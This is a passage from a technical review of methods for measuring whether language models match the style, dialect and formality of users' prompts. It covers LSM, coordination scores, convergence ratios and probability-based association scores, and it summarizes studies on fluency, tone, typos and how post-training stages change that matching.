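Researchers have many ways to score the remaining text. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2025), in *Coordinating Chaos*, reviewed 25 measures of how speakers' language becomes similar. Most of these measure only how similar the two speakers' language is, not whether one speaker's language changes in response to the other's.

Language style matching (LSM) is one of these measures of closeness. If $a$ is the share of words in the prompt that are articles, and $b$ is the share in the reply, the score is

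$$\text{LSM} = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}.$$

It equals 1 when the shares are the same and 0 when only one text contains articles. *Do language models accommodate their users?* applies the formula to nine families of function words and to length, with $a$ and $b$ as the lengths of the two turns.

Unrelated texts can get high scores, because most English texts use articles at similar rates. Suppose half of all texts have 6% articles and the other half have 8%, and someone pairs prompts with replies at random. Half of the pairs score 1 and the other half score $1 - 2/14 \approx 0.86$, for an average of 0.93. Even perfect matching would raise the average by only 0.07, so we can't tell whether a score of 0.93 reflects matching without knowing what random pairs score.

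Short texts make the score erratic. In the movie dialogues used in that study, the average turn is about 11 tokens long, so a single article makes up about 9% of it. If the next turn has no article, the score is 0. If neither turn has one, the formula divides by zero. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator, which gives the pair a perfect score of 1. LSM is also symmetric, so it can't show whether the chatbot is adapting to its user or the user to the chatbot.

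Style embeddings avoid the need to list features in advance. A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, usually after training to give similar lists to texts by the same author. The similarity between a prompt's embedding $u$ and a reply's embedding $v$ is typically the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

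Authors keep returning to the same subjects, so a network that learns to recognize authors may learn to recognize topics. A question and answer about bread can then get a high style-matching score because both are about bread. One test is to compare a pair of texts that share a topic but differ in style with a pair that share a style but differ in topic. If the network's embedding puts the first pair closer together, it mainly measures topic.

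Twin prompts, one sloppy and one careful, reduce this problem because they have the same topic. The experimenter can check whether each reply is closer to the prompt it answers than to the other twin. A reply equally close to both prompts shows no matching, even if both similarities are high.

### Comparing replies across prompts

The other approach is to ask how replies change when prompts do. The score that Blevins calculated for ChatGPT does this, and it comes from Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee. For a marker such as an article, let $a=1$ if the prompt contains one and $b=1$ if the reply does. The score is

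$$P(b=1 \mid a=1) - P(b=1).$$

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee calculated the measure separately for every pair of speakers and then averaged the results, so that two people who always talk alike aren't counted as adapting to each other. *Echoes of power* (2011) extends the measure to groups and gives every speaker equal weight, which keeps a few talkative people from dominating the result.

The measure is designed to treat the presence and absence of a marker differently. The message "What?" contains no article, but a reply with an article is hardly a failure to adapt.

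However, the score also depends on how common the marker is in the prompts. Let $p$ be the share of prompts that contain it, $x$ the chance of the marker in replies to those prompts, and $y$ its chance in replies to the others. The overall chance is $px + (1-p)y$, so the measure equals

$$x - [px + (1-p)y] = (1-p)(x-y).$$

Suppose a marker is 25 percentage points more likely to appear in the reply when it appears in the prompt. The score is 0.20 if a fifth of prompts have the marker and 0.025 if nine tenths do. This dependence on how common the marker is affects comparisons between chatbots and people. ChatGPT's messages tend to be long, so nearly all of them contain an article, and users replying to it can't score far above zero on articles. In Blevins's data, users scored about half as much as ChatGPT, and some of that gap may come from how common the markers were in the messages each side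 was answering. Reporting the difference $x-y$ as well would help to show whether it does.

Length causes a more serious error. Long messages tend to get long replies, and long texts are more likely to contain any given marker at least once. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, point out that these two effects would create apparent matching even on words whose second letter is "r".

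The effect can be large. Suppose every word in every text has a 6% chance of being an article, regardless of who writes it or what it replies to. Half of the exchanges consist of a 10-word message and a 10-word reply, and the other half of a 50-word message and a 50-word reply. The chance of at least one article is 46% in a short text and 95% in a long one. Overall, 71% of replies contain an article, compared with 79% of replies to messages that contain one. The score is 0.086, which is higher than ChatGPT's average of 0.068.

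Gao and colleagues tested for this in transcripts of US Supreme Court hearings and discussions among Wikipedia editors. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the message has a marker reduces uncertainty about whether the reply does. They then recalculated it among replies of similar length. In the court data, the scores fell by a factor of about 6.7 for impersonal pronouns, 4.8 for articles and 5.3 for auxiliary verbs. When judges replied to lawyers, practically no matching remained for five of the eight kinds of word.

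Correcting for length also weakened a well-known conclusion from research, including *Echoes of power*, that connects matching with status. Lawyers matched judges more than judges matched lawyers, but most of that difference disappeared after the correction.

Twin prompts don't remove the problem, because sloppy twins are often shorter than careful ones. An experimenter can write twins of equal length, count markers per 100 words or compare replies of similar length. A regression can handle several such factors at once:

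$$r_i = \alpha_{k(i)} + \beta s_i + \gamma \log L_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is how casual reply $i$ is, $s_i$ is how casual its prompt is, $L_i$ is the length of the reply, and $\alpha_{k(i)}$ is a separate baseline for each topic or request. The slope $\beta$ measures matching.

On real chat logs, topic can distort the slope just as it could distort Anthropic's country averages, and a label like "cooking" won't fully correct for it. Random errors in measuring the prompt's style usually pull $\beta$ toward zero. Controlling for length can also remove part of the effect being measured. If a sloppy prompt makes the model answer briefly, and brevity is part of a casual style, holding length fixed hides some real matching. It is best to report the slope with and without length, since, as Litterer and colleagues note, replications with different modeling decisions have reversed earlier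 findings about coordination and power.

### The convergence ratio

With twin prompts, the regression can give each request its own baseline, so that only differences between twins affect $\beta$. If the prompts in every pair differ by the same amount and the regression omits length, $\beta$ is the average difference between the replies divided by the difference between the prompts. *Answering in the User's Variety* calls this quantity the convergence ratio.

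The researchers first calculate a density for each text:

$$D = \frac{\text{uses of the feature}}{\text{uses} + \text{opportunities}}.$$

An opportunity is a place where the reply uses the standard form but could have used the feature. A reply with three contractions like "don't" and seven full forms like "do not" has a density of 0.30. Counting opportunities matters because a rate per 100 words would make even a casual bulleted list of ingredients look formal. Such a list contains few verbs, and so few contractions.

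If the replies to the casual and standard twins have average densities $D(r_c)$ and $D(r_s)$, and the prompts have $D(x_c)$ and $D(x_s)$, the ratio is

$$CR = \frac{D(r_c) - D(r_s)}{D(x_c) - D(x_s)}.$$

Suppose the casual requests have a density of 0.90 and the standard ones 0.10, while their replies have densities of 0.30 and 0.10 respectively. Then $CR = 0.20/0.80 = 0.25$, so the replies differ a quarter as much as the requests do. The table gives the ratio for this model and four others that answer the same requests, along with the average LSM score for the two twins.

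| Density of replies to casual requests (0.90) | Density of replies to standard requests (0.10) | Average LSM | Convergence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 |

Three of the models get an average LSM of 0.60, even though the style of the request affects the replies of only one of them.

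The ratio doesn't show how casual the replies are overall. Reply densities of 0.60 and 0.40 give the same ratio, 0.25, as densities of 0.30 and 0.10, but the first model uses many casual forms with everybody. The densities should therefore appear next to the ratio. The ratio also becomes unstable when the twins barely differ, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Some features have too few opportunities to appear in a reply. For example, a reply may contain no words that British and American writers spell differently, which leaves the density of the spelling feature undefined. The researchers used density only for features that had three or more opportunities in at least 60% of replies. For other features, they used the rate per 100 words, despite that measure's weakness.

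### The association score

All of these measures use text that the model wrote, so they can miss an association too weak to change the reply. A casual question might greatly raise the probability of a casual answer, but the model might still write the standard answer every time. One can detect this by measuring the probability the model assigns to both answers after each kind of question.

Take the sloppy bread question $x_c$ and its careful twin $x_s$. Write two replies with the same content, such as "yep you can, it'll just come out denser" ($y_c$) and "Yes, you can, but it will come out denser." ($y_s$). Let $\ell(y \mid x)$ be the log-probability of reply $y$ after prompt $x$, divided by the number of tokens in the reply. The association score is

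$$A = [\ell(y_c \mid x_c) - \ell(y_s \mid x_c)] - [\ell(y_c \mid x_s) - \ell(y_s \mid x_s)].$$

Suppose that after the sloppy prompt the model gives the casual reply $-1.2$ nats per token and the standard reply $-1.5$ (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). After the careful prompt, it gives them $-1.9$ and $-1.4$. Then

$$A = [-1.2 - (-1.5)] - [-1.9 - (-1.4)] = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.$$

The model favors the casual reply by 0.3 after the sloppy prompt and disfavors it by 0.5 after the careful one, so the score is 0.8. Any preference that doesn't depend on the prompt cancels out. If post-training lowered the casual reply's log-probability by 3 nats per token after both prompts, the model would almost never write it, but the score would still be 0.8.

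The score is an average per token, so small values can matter. If both replies are 100 tokens long, a score of 0.02 adds up to 2 nats, and the odds of the casual reply over the standard one are about seven times higher after the sloppy prompt.

The association score adapts the matching bonus from *Answering in the User's Variety*. The matching bonus uses the change in log-probability between two successive training stages, while the association score uses the log-probabilities of a single model. For the same prompts and replies, a stage's matching bonus equals the association score after that stage minus the score before it.

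The score needs access to the probabilities of text that the model didn't write, which companies often don't offer for their chatbots. It can also mislead:

- A casual reply that repeats words from the sloppy prompt gains probability from copying. Its casual features should be ones that the prompt doesn't contain.
- Misspelled words often break into several tokens, and the later pieces are easy to predict from the earlier ones. This spreads the effect of the misspelling over more tokens and can shrink the average.
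- The experimenter chose the replies. If the model would never write anything like either of them, the score may say little about its normal behavior.

### Baselines

Any measure of closeness needs, at minimum, a baseline of random pairs. *Do language models accommodate their users?* has models replace one speaker's turns in existing dialogues. It compares each model-written turn with an utterance from a random conversation in the same collection and with the original human turn. The human turn is a good baseline because it answers the same message.

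Random pairs usually differ in topic too, so scoring higher than they do doesn't prove that the style of the previous message affected the reply. Gao and colleagues shuffled one speaker's replies within each conversation, which keeps the people and the general subject the same but breaks the link between a message and its reply. If the score stays as high after shuffling, the conversation as a whole produced it. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee compared a message with the other speaker's next reply and with the one after that, and found that matching was always lower when they skipped a turn. For separate chatbot prompts, one could shuffle replies among prompts on the same topic.

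The choice of measure and baseline can change the conclusion. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee found significant matching in movie scripts for all nine families of function words. *Do language models accommodate their users?* takes 1,000 conversations from the same collection, compares the LSM scores of the scriptwriters' lines with those of random utterances, and finds significant matching only for auxiliary verbs. The smaller sample probably explains some of the difference, but LSM is also a crude measure for turns of 11 tokens.

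Nieth and colleagues made a different human baseline by repeatedly drawing two separate sets of human texts from one register and measuring how far apart their features were. The distance between a model's texts and human texts means little unless it is larger than this. The equivalent for twin prompts would be to have people answer the same requests, with different people seeing each twin.

### Errors in detectors and judges

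Automatic detectors make more mistakes on some varieties than on others. *Answering in the User's Variety* tested its detectors on replies to Standard English users, which should contain almost no dialect. The detector for a missing third-person "-s" flagged up to 59% of these replies, and the one for a missing "is" or "are" flagged up to 51%. The study excluded both features from its AAE score, so its main example, "who keep dragging me", doesn't count toward it.

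The remaining detectors still did badly on real users' messages. They flagged some requests in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, as containing AAE or Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), but a panel of annotators confirmed only three of the 18 it checked. Many of the false alarms came from templates, code and names. The researchers therefore applied the detectors only to models' replies, where false alarms were about as common for both twins, with 146 hits in replies to AAE requests and 121 in replies to their standard twins. Subtracting one twin's score from the other's largely cancels errors like these. Missed features, however, lower the measured difference.

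Scores for different varieties are hard to compare because the British score is based mostly on spelling and the AAE score mostly on grammar. If a model matches British English more, it may be responding to the variety's prestige, or spelling may simply be easier to match than grammar.

Measures of formality also need checking against human judgments. The researchers first used a formula based on parts of speech, which suggested that replies to dialect speakers were often more formal after supervised fine-tuning. When the panel compared pairs of replies, it saw a difference in 15 pairs, and the formula matched the panel's choice in only 9 of them. A classifier trained on formal and informal sentences matched it in 12, and the apparent effect disappeared when the researchers used the classifier instead. They ran the classifier after seeing the panel's labels, but had named it in their original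 plan.

Language models can also judge replies, but the two that labeled the same replies as the panel matched it less often on formality than on dialect features. On whether a dialect feature was present, the labels from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b matched the panel's on 43 of 44 items, and those from Qwen3-8B matched on 34. On formality, the panel labeled 25 of 40 pairs equally formal, while gpt-oss-20b gave that label to three and Qwen3-8B to none. When the panel saw a difference, the models' labels usually matched its direction.

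A judge like this will report differences in formality that people don't notice. Random errors only add noise, but a consistent bias, such as rating longer replies as more formal, could produce a false effect. An experimenter can hide the prompt from the judge, show each pair in both orders and include pairs that people have already rated as equally formal. The equal pairs are the most useful check because they show how often the judge finds a difference when there isn't one.

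## What measurements of style matching have found

Language models clearly reuse words from the message they are answering. The evidence that they also match its style is weaker and varies by feature. Current assistants mostly don't carry a user's spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies. Carelessly written prompts seem to get somewhat worse answers, but possibly for reasons unrelated to style matching.

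### Completing other people's conversations

*Do language models accommodate their users?* is the broadest comparison, with sixteen models. It covers four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Meta's Llama 3, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (one that has been through post-training). Each model took over one speaker's part in 707 everyday conversations, 1,000 movie-script conversations and 1,000 NPR radio interviews. It read at least five turns before its first reply, and each reply was limited to 40 tokens.

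Testing 16 models on three collections gives 48 cases. The table shows the number of cases in which the model's replies were significantly closer in style to the previous turn than random utterances were, and the number in which they were significantly closer than the original human replies were.

| Feature | Closer than random utterances (of 48) | Closer than human replies (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
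| Words shared with the previous turn | 41 | 38 |
| Proper nouns shared with the previous turn | 48 | 17 |
| Length | 39 | 30 |
| Individual families of function words | 18 to 42 | 5 to 27 |

Shared words give the clearest result. In the everyday conversations, 24% of the words in human replies also appeared in the previous turn, compared with 31% to 34% for base models. But attention heads that copy recent tokens could produce all of this matching of wording. The result for length needs checking, because the paper lists the same sixteen length scores for the radio interviews as for the movies, to five decimal places. If the mistake is only in the printed table, the counts may still be right.

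Function words come closer to measuring style. Averaging the paper's LSM scores over the eight base models and the eight instruction-tuned ones gives:

| Collection | Random utterances | Human replies | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversations | 0.505 | 0.538 | 0.574 | 0.533 |
| Movie scripts | 0.523 | 0.532 | 0.586 | 0.522 |
| Radio interviews | 0.480 | 0.530 | 0.525 | 0.527 |

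The paper concludes that instruction-tuned models converge less than base models. This is true of the first two collections, but in the radio interviews the two kinds of model score about the same. In the movie dialogues, the instruction-tuned models' responses are on average no closer to the previous turn than random utterances are.

Even the base models' high scores may not reflect matching. Only 27% of the human utterances contained a quantifier, such as "some" or "many", and LSM gives a perfect score when neither turn contains one. A model that never used quantifiers would therefore score about 0.73 on them without any matching. The largest base Llama model used quantifiers less than people did, and to about the same extent whether or not the previous turn had one. In the everyday conversations, base models scored about 0.70 on quantifiers and human replies scored 0.59.

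The reverse is true of conjunctions. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model used more of them than the person it replaced in 47% of its replies, which lowered its score. Part of the gap between base and instruction-tuned models therefore arises because they use certain words at different rates, whoever they are talking to. Post-training may have changed how they respond to the other speaker's style less than one would infer from the scores.

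Instruction tuning did not reduce every kind of repetition. In the everyday conversations, the overlap in proper nouns was 1.5% for people, 1.4% to 2.2% for base models, and 3.7% to 6.7% for instruction-tuned models. Repeating a name is a matter of content, so this doesn't contradict the results for function words, but it shows why an overall claim about "convergence" can mislead.

None of the paper's 24 correlations between model size and convergence is significant, so the study has not established the further claim in its abstract that larger models converge less. With only eight models in each correlation, it could easily have missed a real trend.

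On most measures, a model's first reply resembled the earlier turns of the speaker it was replacing more than it resembled the other speaker's turns, as the human replies did. This fits the idea that a model continues a particular author's style, and a general tendency to repeat whatever came last would not easily explain it. The exception was names, which the models repeated mainly from the latest turn. A chatbot's user is in the position of the other speaker, so the weaker resemblance is the relevant one for chatbots.

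### ChatGPT and its users

Assistants are rarely asked to complete a scripted dialogue. Blevins later measured convergence in real conversations from WildChat, where users talked to GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. ChatGPT's function-word score was 0.068, roughly twice the human scores. That score is an average over nine families of words, and it is raised most by negations, such as "not" and "never", which scored 0.213. Without negations, ChatGPT's average falls to 0.050, compared with 0.029 for its users and 0.041 for people in everyday conversations with each other.

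The negations in a reply may reflect the content of the user's message more than its style. If a user asks why a program doesn't run, for example, the answer will probably say what the program doesn't do. Without negations, ChatGPT scores only slightly higher on style matching than the people in everyday conversations, and a difference in message lengths could easily explain a gap of that size.

In Blevins's study, ChatGPT matched its users' nouns much more closely, scoring 0.442, compared with 0.141 for its users and 0.103 to 0.132 for people talking to each other. This was the strongest matching in the study, but noun scores mostly reflect wording and topic.

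ChatGPT scored higher than its users on both nouns and function words in all eight languages that Blevins examined. The average for function words ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, but the Italian average covers only five of the nine families, so the two numbers aren't comparable. Blevins had data on conversations between people only in English, so we don't know whether ChatGPT also exceeds the usual human rate in the other languages.

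If a model infers a source from what the user writes, it might match the user more closely as the conversation goes on. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, looked for this in 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o. They compared the function words in each turn with those in the partner's previous turn and in a random turn from another conversation. The model's adaptation was strongest in its first reply and then levelled off, while users' pronoun use gradually became more like the model's.

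Blevins found no consistent change over time on either side. Of 32 trends, 10 were significant, some upward and some downward. The two studies measure different things, and Blevins points out that both can be right because a user who adapts at a steady rate from turn to turn may still grow more similar to the model.

The strong style match in the first reply is what we would expect if the model quickly inferred a source from the user's opening message. But the task could also explain some of the match, because the opening message usually sets the task, while a random turn from another conversation, used for comparison, usually belongs to a different one. Someone who writes "I need a cover letter for my first job" will get a text full of "I" and "my", however formally or casually they asked.

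### Less fluent prompts

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studied people who write to a model in imperfect English. These users might ask for help with an email and get a draft that repeats the mistakes in their request.

The researchers took real requests for writing help from chat logs and had a language model translate the Chinese ones into English at chosen levels of fluency, from 1 to 4 on five scales: content, organization, vocabulary, language use (grammar and sentence construction) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting). At the lowest level, one request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The translation step produced 190,911 variants, and 34 open-weight models answered a random sample of 5,000.

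Spelling and grammar mistakes mostly did not carry over from prompts to replies. The number of errors an automatic checker found in the replies had little relation to the fluency of the prompt. The GPT-3 guide predicted that a model would continue the errors in its prompt. That now looks like poor guidance for finished assistants, though base models may differ.

Other qualities did seem to carry over from prompt to reply. Prompts with better content, organization and vocabulary got replies that scored higher on those scales. More fluent prompts also got better answers overall. Each point on a prompt scale went with 0.04 to 0.14 more points of answer quality, rated from 1 to 5, so moving from the bottom to the top of a single prompt scale would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

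A style association could produce these results, with the model answering a clumsy prompt as if it belonged to a clumsy text, but so could a less clear request. The content scale in particular doesn't measure style. The instructions for its lowest level ask for ideas that are "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", so a prompt written to that level gives the model less information to use in its answer.

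Human ratings give some reassurance that the translations preserved the original meaning. They averaged 4.13 on a scale from 1 to 5 in a sample of 100 translations, and were no worse at low levels of content. However, the language model that judged the replies was given a clean reference translation instead of the prompt that the models had answered, so it could mark a reply down for missing a detail that the variant had made unclear. This is a sensible way to measure whether users get what they wanted, but it mixes any effect of style with the effect of lost information.

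Most of the 5,000 prompts also ask for different things, and the main analysis has no separate baseline for each request. A detailed request for a business plan may get a better-organized reply than a vague request for a poem, regardless of how well either is written. To reduce this problem, Zhou and colleagues paired Chinese requests with similar meanings, translated them at different levels of fluency, and compared the quality of the replies within each pair. Prompts with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still got better replies. Organization made almost no difference, and prompts with better language use got worse replies.

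The result for mechanics fits the unclear-request explanation well. Misspellings in the prompt do not reappear in the reply, but the reply is less useful, as we would expect if the model sometimes misunderstood the request. The result for vocabulary is harder to interpret, because a richer vocabulary can make a request more precise as well as more polished. In fiction writing, prompts with better vocabulary got lower-quality replies.

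Negative coefficients also appear in the analysis of mirroring. With the other scales held fixed, prompts with better language use and mechanics tended to get replies that scored lower. No simple style association predicts this, and the likeliest explanation is that the scales overlap too much for the regression to separate them. The researchers left organization out of the main analysis of quality because its variance inflation factor was above 5. This factor is

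$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1-R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one variable that the others predict. A value above 5 means that the other variables predict more than 80% of the variation in organization. With that much overlap, a regression can easily give one scale too much credit and another a negative coefficient to compensate. The mirroring analysis nevertheless kept organization in, so the finding that models mirror organization in particular is shaky.

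The scoring is another reason for doubt. The same language model scored prompts and replies for fluency, and its scores correlated at only 0.47 with the known proficiency levels of 656 texts by learners. The separate judge's scores for reply quality correlated at 0.55 with the average of two human annotators' scores. If the fluency judge gave longer texts higher scores, for example, that bias could create apparent mirroring, because the mirroring analysis doesn't control for length.

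That analysis and the comparison of matched pairs used replies from Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, none of which is among the 34 models. The conclusion about mirroring therefore depends on three models. The study gives good evidence that less fluent prompts get somewhat worse answers, and weak evidence that models match the organization or vocabulary of a prompt.

### Rudeness, typos and casual questions

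Studies of tone usually measure accuracy, so they can only show whether the wording of a prompt affects how good the answer is. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. The test had 50 questions, so the difference is two questions. When they reran the test in February 2026, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%.

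That rerun comes from a larger study with the same main title. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) also gave four models 570 questions in seven tones, which they set by adding sentences such as "Hey gofer, figure this out" before the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the tones.

| Model | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
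| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 percentage points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did worse with very rude prompts than with neutral ones here, but on the original 50 questions it had scored 92% with very rude prompts and 84% with neutral ones. The effect of rudeness evidently depends on the model and the questions.

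Some of the small differences are statistically significant. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, by about three questions out of 570. But the test compared repeated runs on the same questions, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would hold for other questions.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that rudeness lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. In 36 comparisons of very rude prompts with neutral or very polite ones, models were less accurate with the rude prompt in 27 and more accurate in only 5. None of the differences was significant for the Gemini model. These results conflict with the original claim about GPT-4o, and the failed rerun makes that claim hard to defend. There is stronger evidence that threats have large effects on some models, but a threat adds content to the prompt as well as changing its tone.

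The evidence on typos is more consistent. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) added errors to the translation instructions they gave six models, but left the sentences to be translated intact. Translation scores fell as the errors became more severe. The correlation between the translation score and the instruction's similarity to the original instruction was 0.49 for realistic misspellings, 0.44 for informal wording and 0.18 for awkward phrasing. For informal wording, the correlation ranged from 0.88 with one original instruction to -0.17 with another. The choice of original instruction also mattered more than most of the errors did.

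The researchers read the outputs and found that the models had followed the instruction less strictly, for example by repeating the original sentence or adding comments, and the automatic scores penalized the extra text. The translations themselves usually hadn't become much worse, though GPT-4o-mini's lower scores more often reflected worse translations. Gemini explained its choice of words more often as the errors increased. It might have inferred that the user was a language learner who would welcome an explanation, but the experiment didn't test this.

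Some models could translate even when a person couldn't read the instruction, presumably because the names of the languages and the sentence to translate were still legible. A few typos therefore probably don't lead a model to imitate an incompetent translator. If they did, the translations themselves should have been worse.

A casual question can also get a worse answer because of software outside the language model. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant documents for the model to read before it answers. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions to be less formal, more polite, harder to read or ungrammatical. On one set of questions, informal rewriting made one search program 40% less likely to find the answer in its top five passages, and another 16% less likely. Averaged over all the question sets, typos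 reduced success by 18.5% and politeness by 6.5%.

The informal rewrites were also about 14 tokens longer on average. One of them reads "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!", and the extra words give the search program more irrelevant text to match. On another set of questions, the rewrites lowered the whole system's accuracy by 22.5%, but by only 10.8% when the language model answered without searching. Roughly half of the whole system's loss seems to come from the search, and associations in the language model could not explain that half.

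### From replies to training data

All of these studies changed or compared prompts and then examined the replies. None examined a model's training text, or changed that text to see whether the matching changed too. *Do language models accommodate their users?* suggests that convergence comes from pretraining on "complete, often single-author documents", which is the usual explanation. The high scores of base models are consistent with this explanation, but also with copying and with a low overall use of some function words. Google and Meta have not published the pretraining text of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, so outsiders can't check whether the style of one turn in that text predicts the style of the next.

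Assistants don't reproduce their users' spelling mistakes, which is the most useful clue to where style matching comes from. A model that only copied recent tokens, or only continued a badly spelled document, would reproduce some of them. Either the models never had a strong tendency to do this, or post-training removed it. Testing the base versions of the same models could show which. The 34 models include three from the OLMo family, whose intermediate checkpoints are public, but Zhou and colleagues tested only the finished versions.

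## Which stage of training strengthens or weakens the link

An experimenter can measure how a stage of training affects style matching by sending the same twin prompts to two copies of the model, one saved just before the stage and one just after. If nothing else differs, the change in the score is the effect of that stage.

### Comparing checkpoints

*Answering in the User's Variety* compares the public checkpoints of ten lineages, each a series of checkpoints that starts from one base model. Four are sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and two are Olmo 3 models. Three are Tülu models, which the Allen Institute made by post-training Meta's Llama, and the last is Zephyr, which Hugging Face built on a Mistral base model. The comparison includes the base model for every lineage except the Tülu ones, which start at SFT. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes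 a newer model that would also allow this comparison, with public checkpoints from pretraining through reinforcement learning.

Models usually learn during SFT to use a chat template, the fixed formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Every checkpoint from SFT onward can receive requests in the same template. The step from base model to SFT may therefore change both the training and the prompt format, while later steps change only the training.

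The study's six varieties are British, Australian, Appalachian and African American English (AAE), Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin. Its main measure is the convergence ratio, which is 1 when replies differ as much as the requests do. The table shows the results for OLMo-2-7B. The base model has two columns, one for requests placed in a transcript of a conversation with "a helpful assistant" and one for requests in the chat template.

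| Style of the request | Base, transcript | Base, chat template | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0.171 | 0.174 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| Informal Standard English | 0.023 | 0.413 | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| AAE | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Singlish | 0.004 | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The base model matches British spelling to about the same extent in both framings. SFT reduces this matching by almost a third, and DPO then halves what remains.

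The effect of SFT on informality matching depends on the framing. In one model, SFT raised matching from 0.023 to 0.039 under the transcript framing but removed nine tenths of it under the chat template. The main results use the transcript figure, so a reader who saw only those would conclude that this model had little informality matching to lose. SFT lowered informality matching under all three framings in only three of the six lineages tested. The same was true of spelling.

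The latent-source account may explain why the transcript matters so much. A heading that introduces a helpful assistant is strong evidence about the kind of text that will follow, so the user's casual style adds little. The heading doesn't indicate whether the assistant is British, so the spelling of the request is still informative. This can't be the whole explanation, since the Mistral model that Zephyr is built on scored 0.422 for informality in the main results. Perhaps OLMo 2 had seen more transcripts in training of assistants that write tidily, but the study didn't test this.

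The evidence about DPO is much stronger because the template stays the same. DPO made models match informality less in all ten lineages and British spelling less in nine. In the tenth, Olmo 3.1 32B, the spelling score barely changed, from 0.075 to 0.078.

### What post-training leaves in place

Formal requests still get more formal replies at every stage. After DPO, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.141 for formality and 0.009 for informality. Users can therefore still make the model's replies more formal after post-training, but hardly more casual.

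The model also keeps the ability to write in AAE. When OLMo-2-7B after DPO was instructed by a system prompt to reply in the user's variety, it used AAE features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default. A vaguer instruction to match the user's "style and register" had a much smaller effect, raising the score for British spelling from 0.058 to 0.104 and for AAE only from 0.001 to 0.003.

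According to the study, even base models mirror dialect grammar only weakly. On its main requests, in which a program inserted features of African American English (AAE), the base OLMo-2-7B had an AAE score of at most 0.022 in any framing. On real AAE tweets, the same model scored 0.003 with the transcript, 0.080 with the bare text and 0.150 with the chat template. After DPO it scored 0.009. The base model may respond more to natural AAE than to inserted features, so the low scores in the main experiment probably understate how much mirroring post-training removed.

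Finished commercial chatbots can still match some language varieties. The researchers tested five, including GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None scored above 0.053 for informality or 0.009 for AAE, but they scored between 0.089 and 0.207 for British spelling and between 0.116 and 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. The chatbots' developers don't publish earlier checkpoints, so we can't tell whether the Pidgin matching began before or during post-training.

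Before the main experiments, the researchers ranked the varieties by prestige, using studies of people's attitudes. British English came first, Australian second, and the other four tied for last. The rank correlation between prestige and matching on OLMo-2-7B was 0.778 in the base model and 0.845 after DPO. From this, the researchers concluded that post-training lowered matching but did not create the order among the varieties.

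These correlations are less informative than they seem. With four varieties tied for last, the highest possible value is 0.845, and swapping British and Australian English gives 0.778. We learn only that the model matched these two varieties more than the other four, both before and after post-training. Even that may not reflect prestige, since the study measures these two mainly by spelling and the others by grammar and vocabulary.

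Several of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They expected DPO to widen the gap between prestigious and stigmatized varieties more than SFT did, but the gap narrowed in all ten lineages. They expected finished models to keep matching informal Standard English while ignoring dialect, but the models largely stopped matching informal Standard English too. They also expected models to produce at least 70% of dialect features at half the authentic rate or more when asked. Only OLMo-2-7B did, and only before correcting for detector errors.

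### How an update can favor some users when replies look alike

After DPO, the model answers almost everyone in Standard English. This shift could hide smaller changes, such as a stronger association with one variety and a weaker association with another. The matching bonus measures these changes using the model's probabilities.

The idea comes from the mathematics of training with rewards. In the ideal case, a reward $r(x,y)$ for reply $y$ to prompt $x$ turns the old model into

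$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\beta$ limits how far the model moves. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

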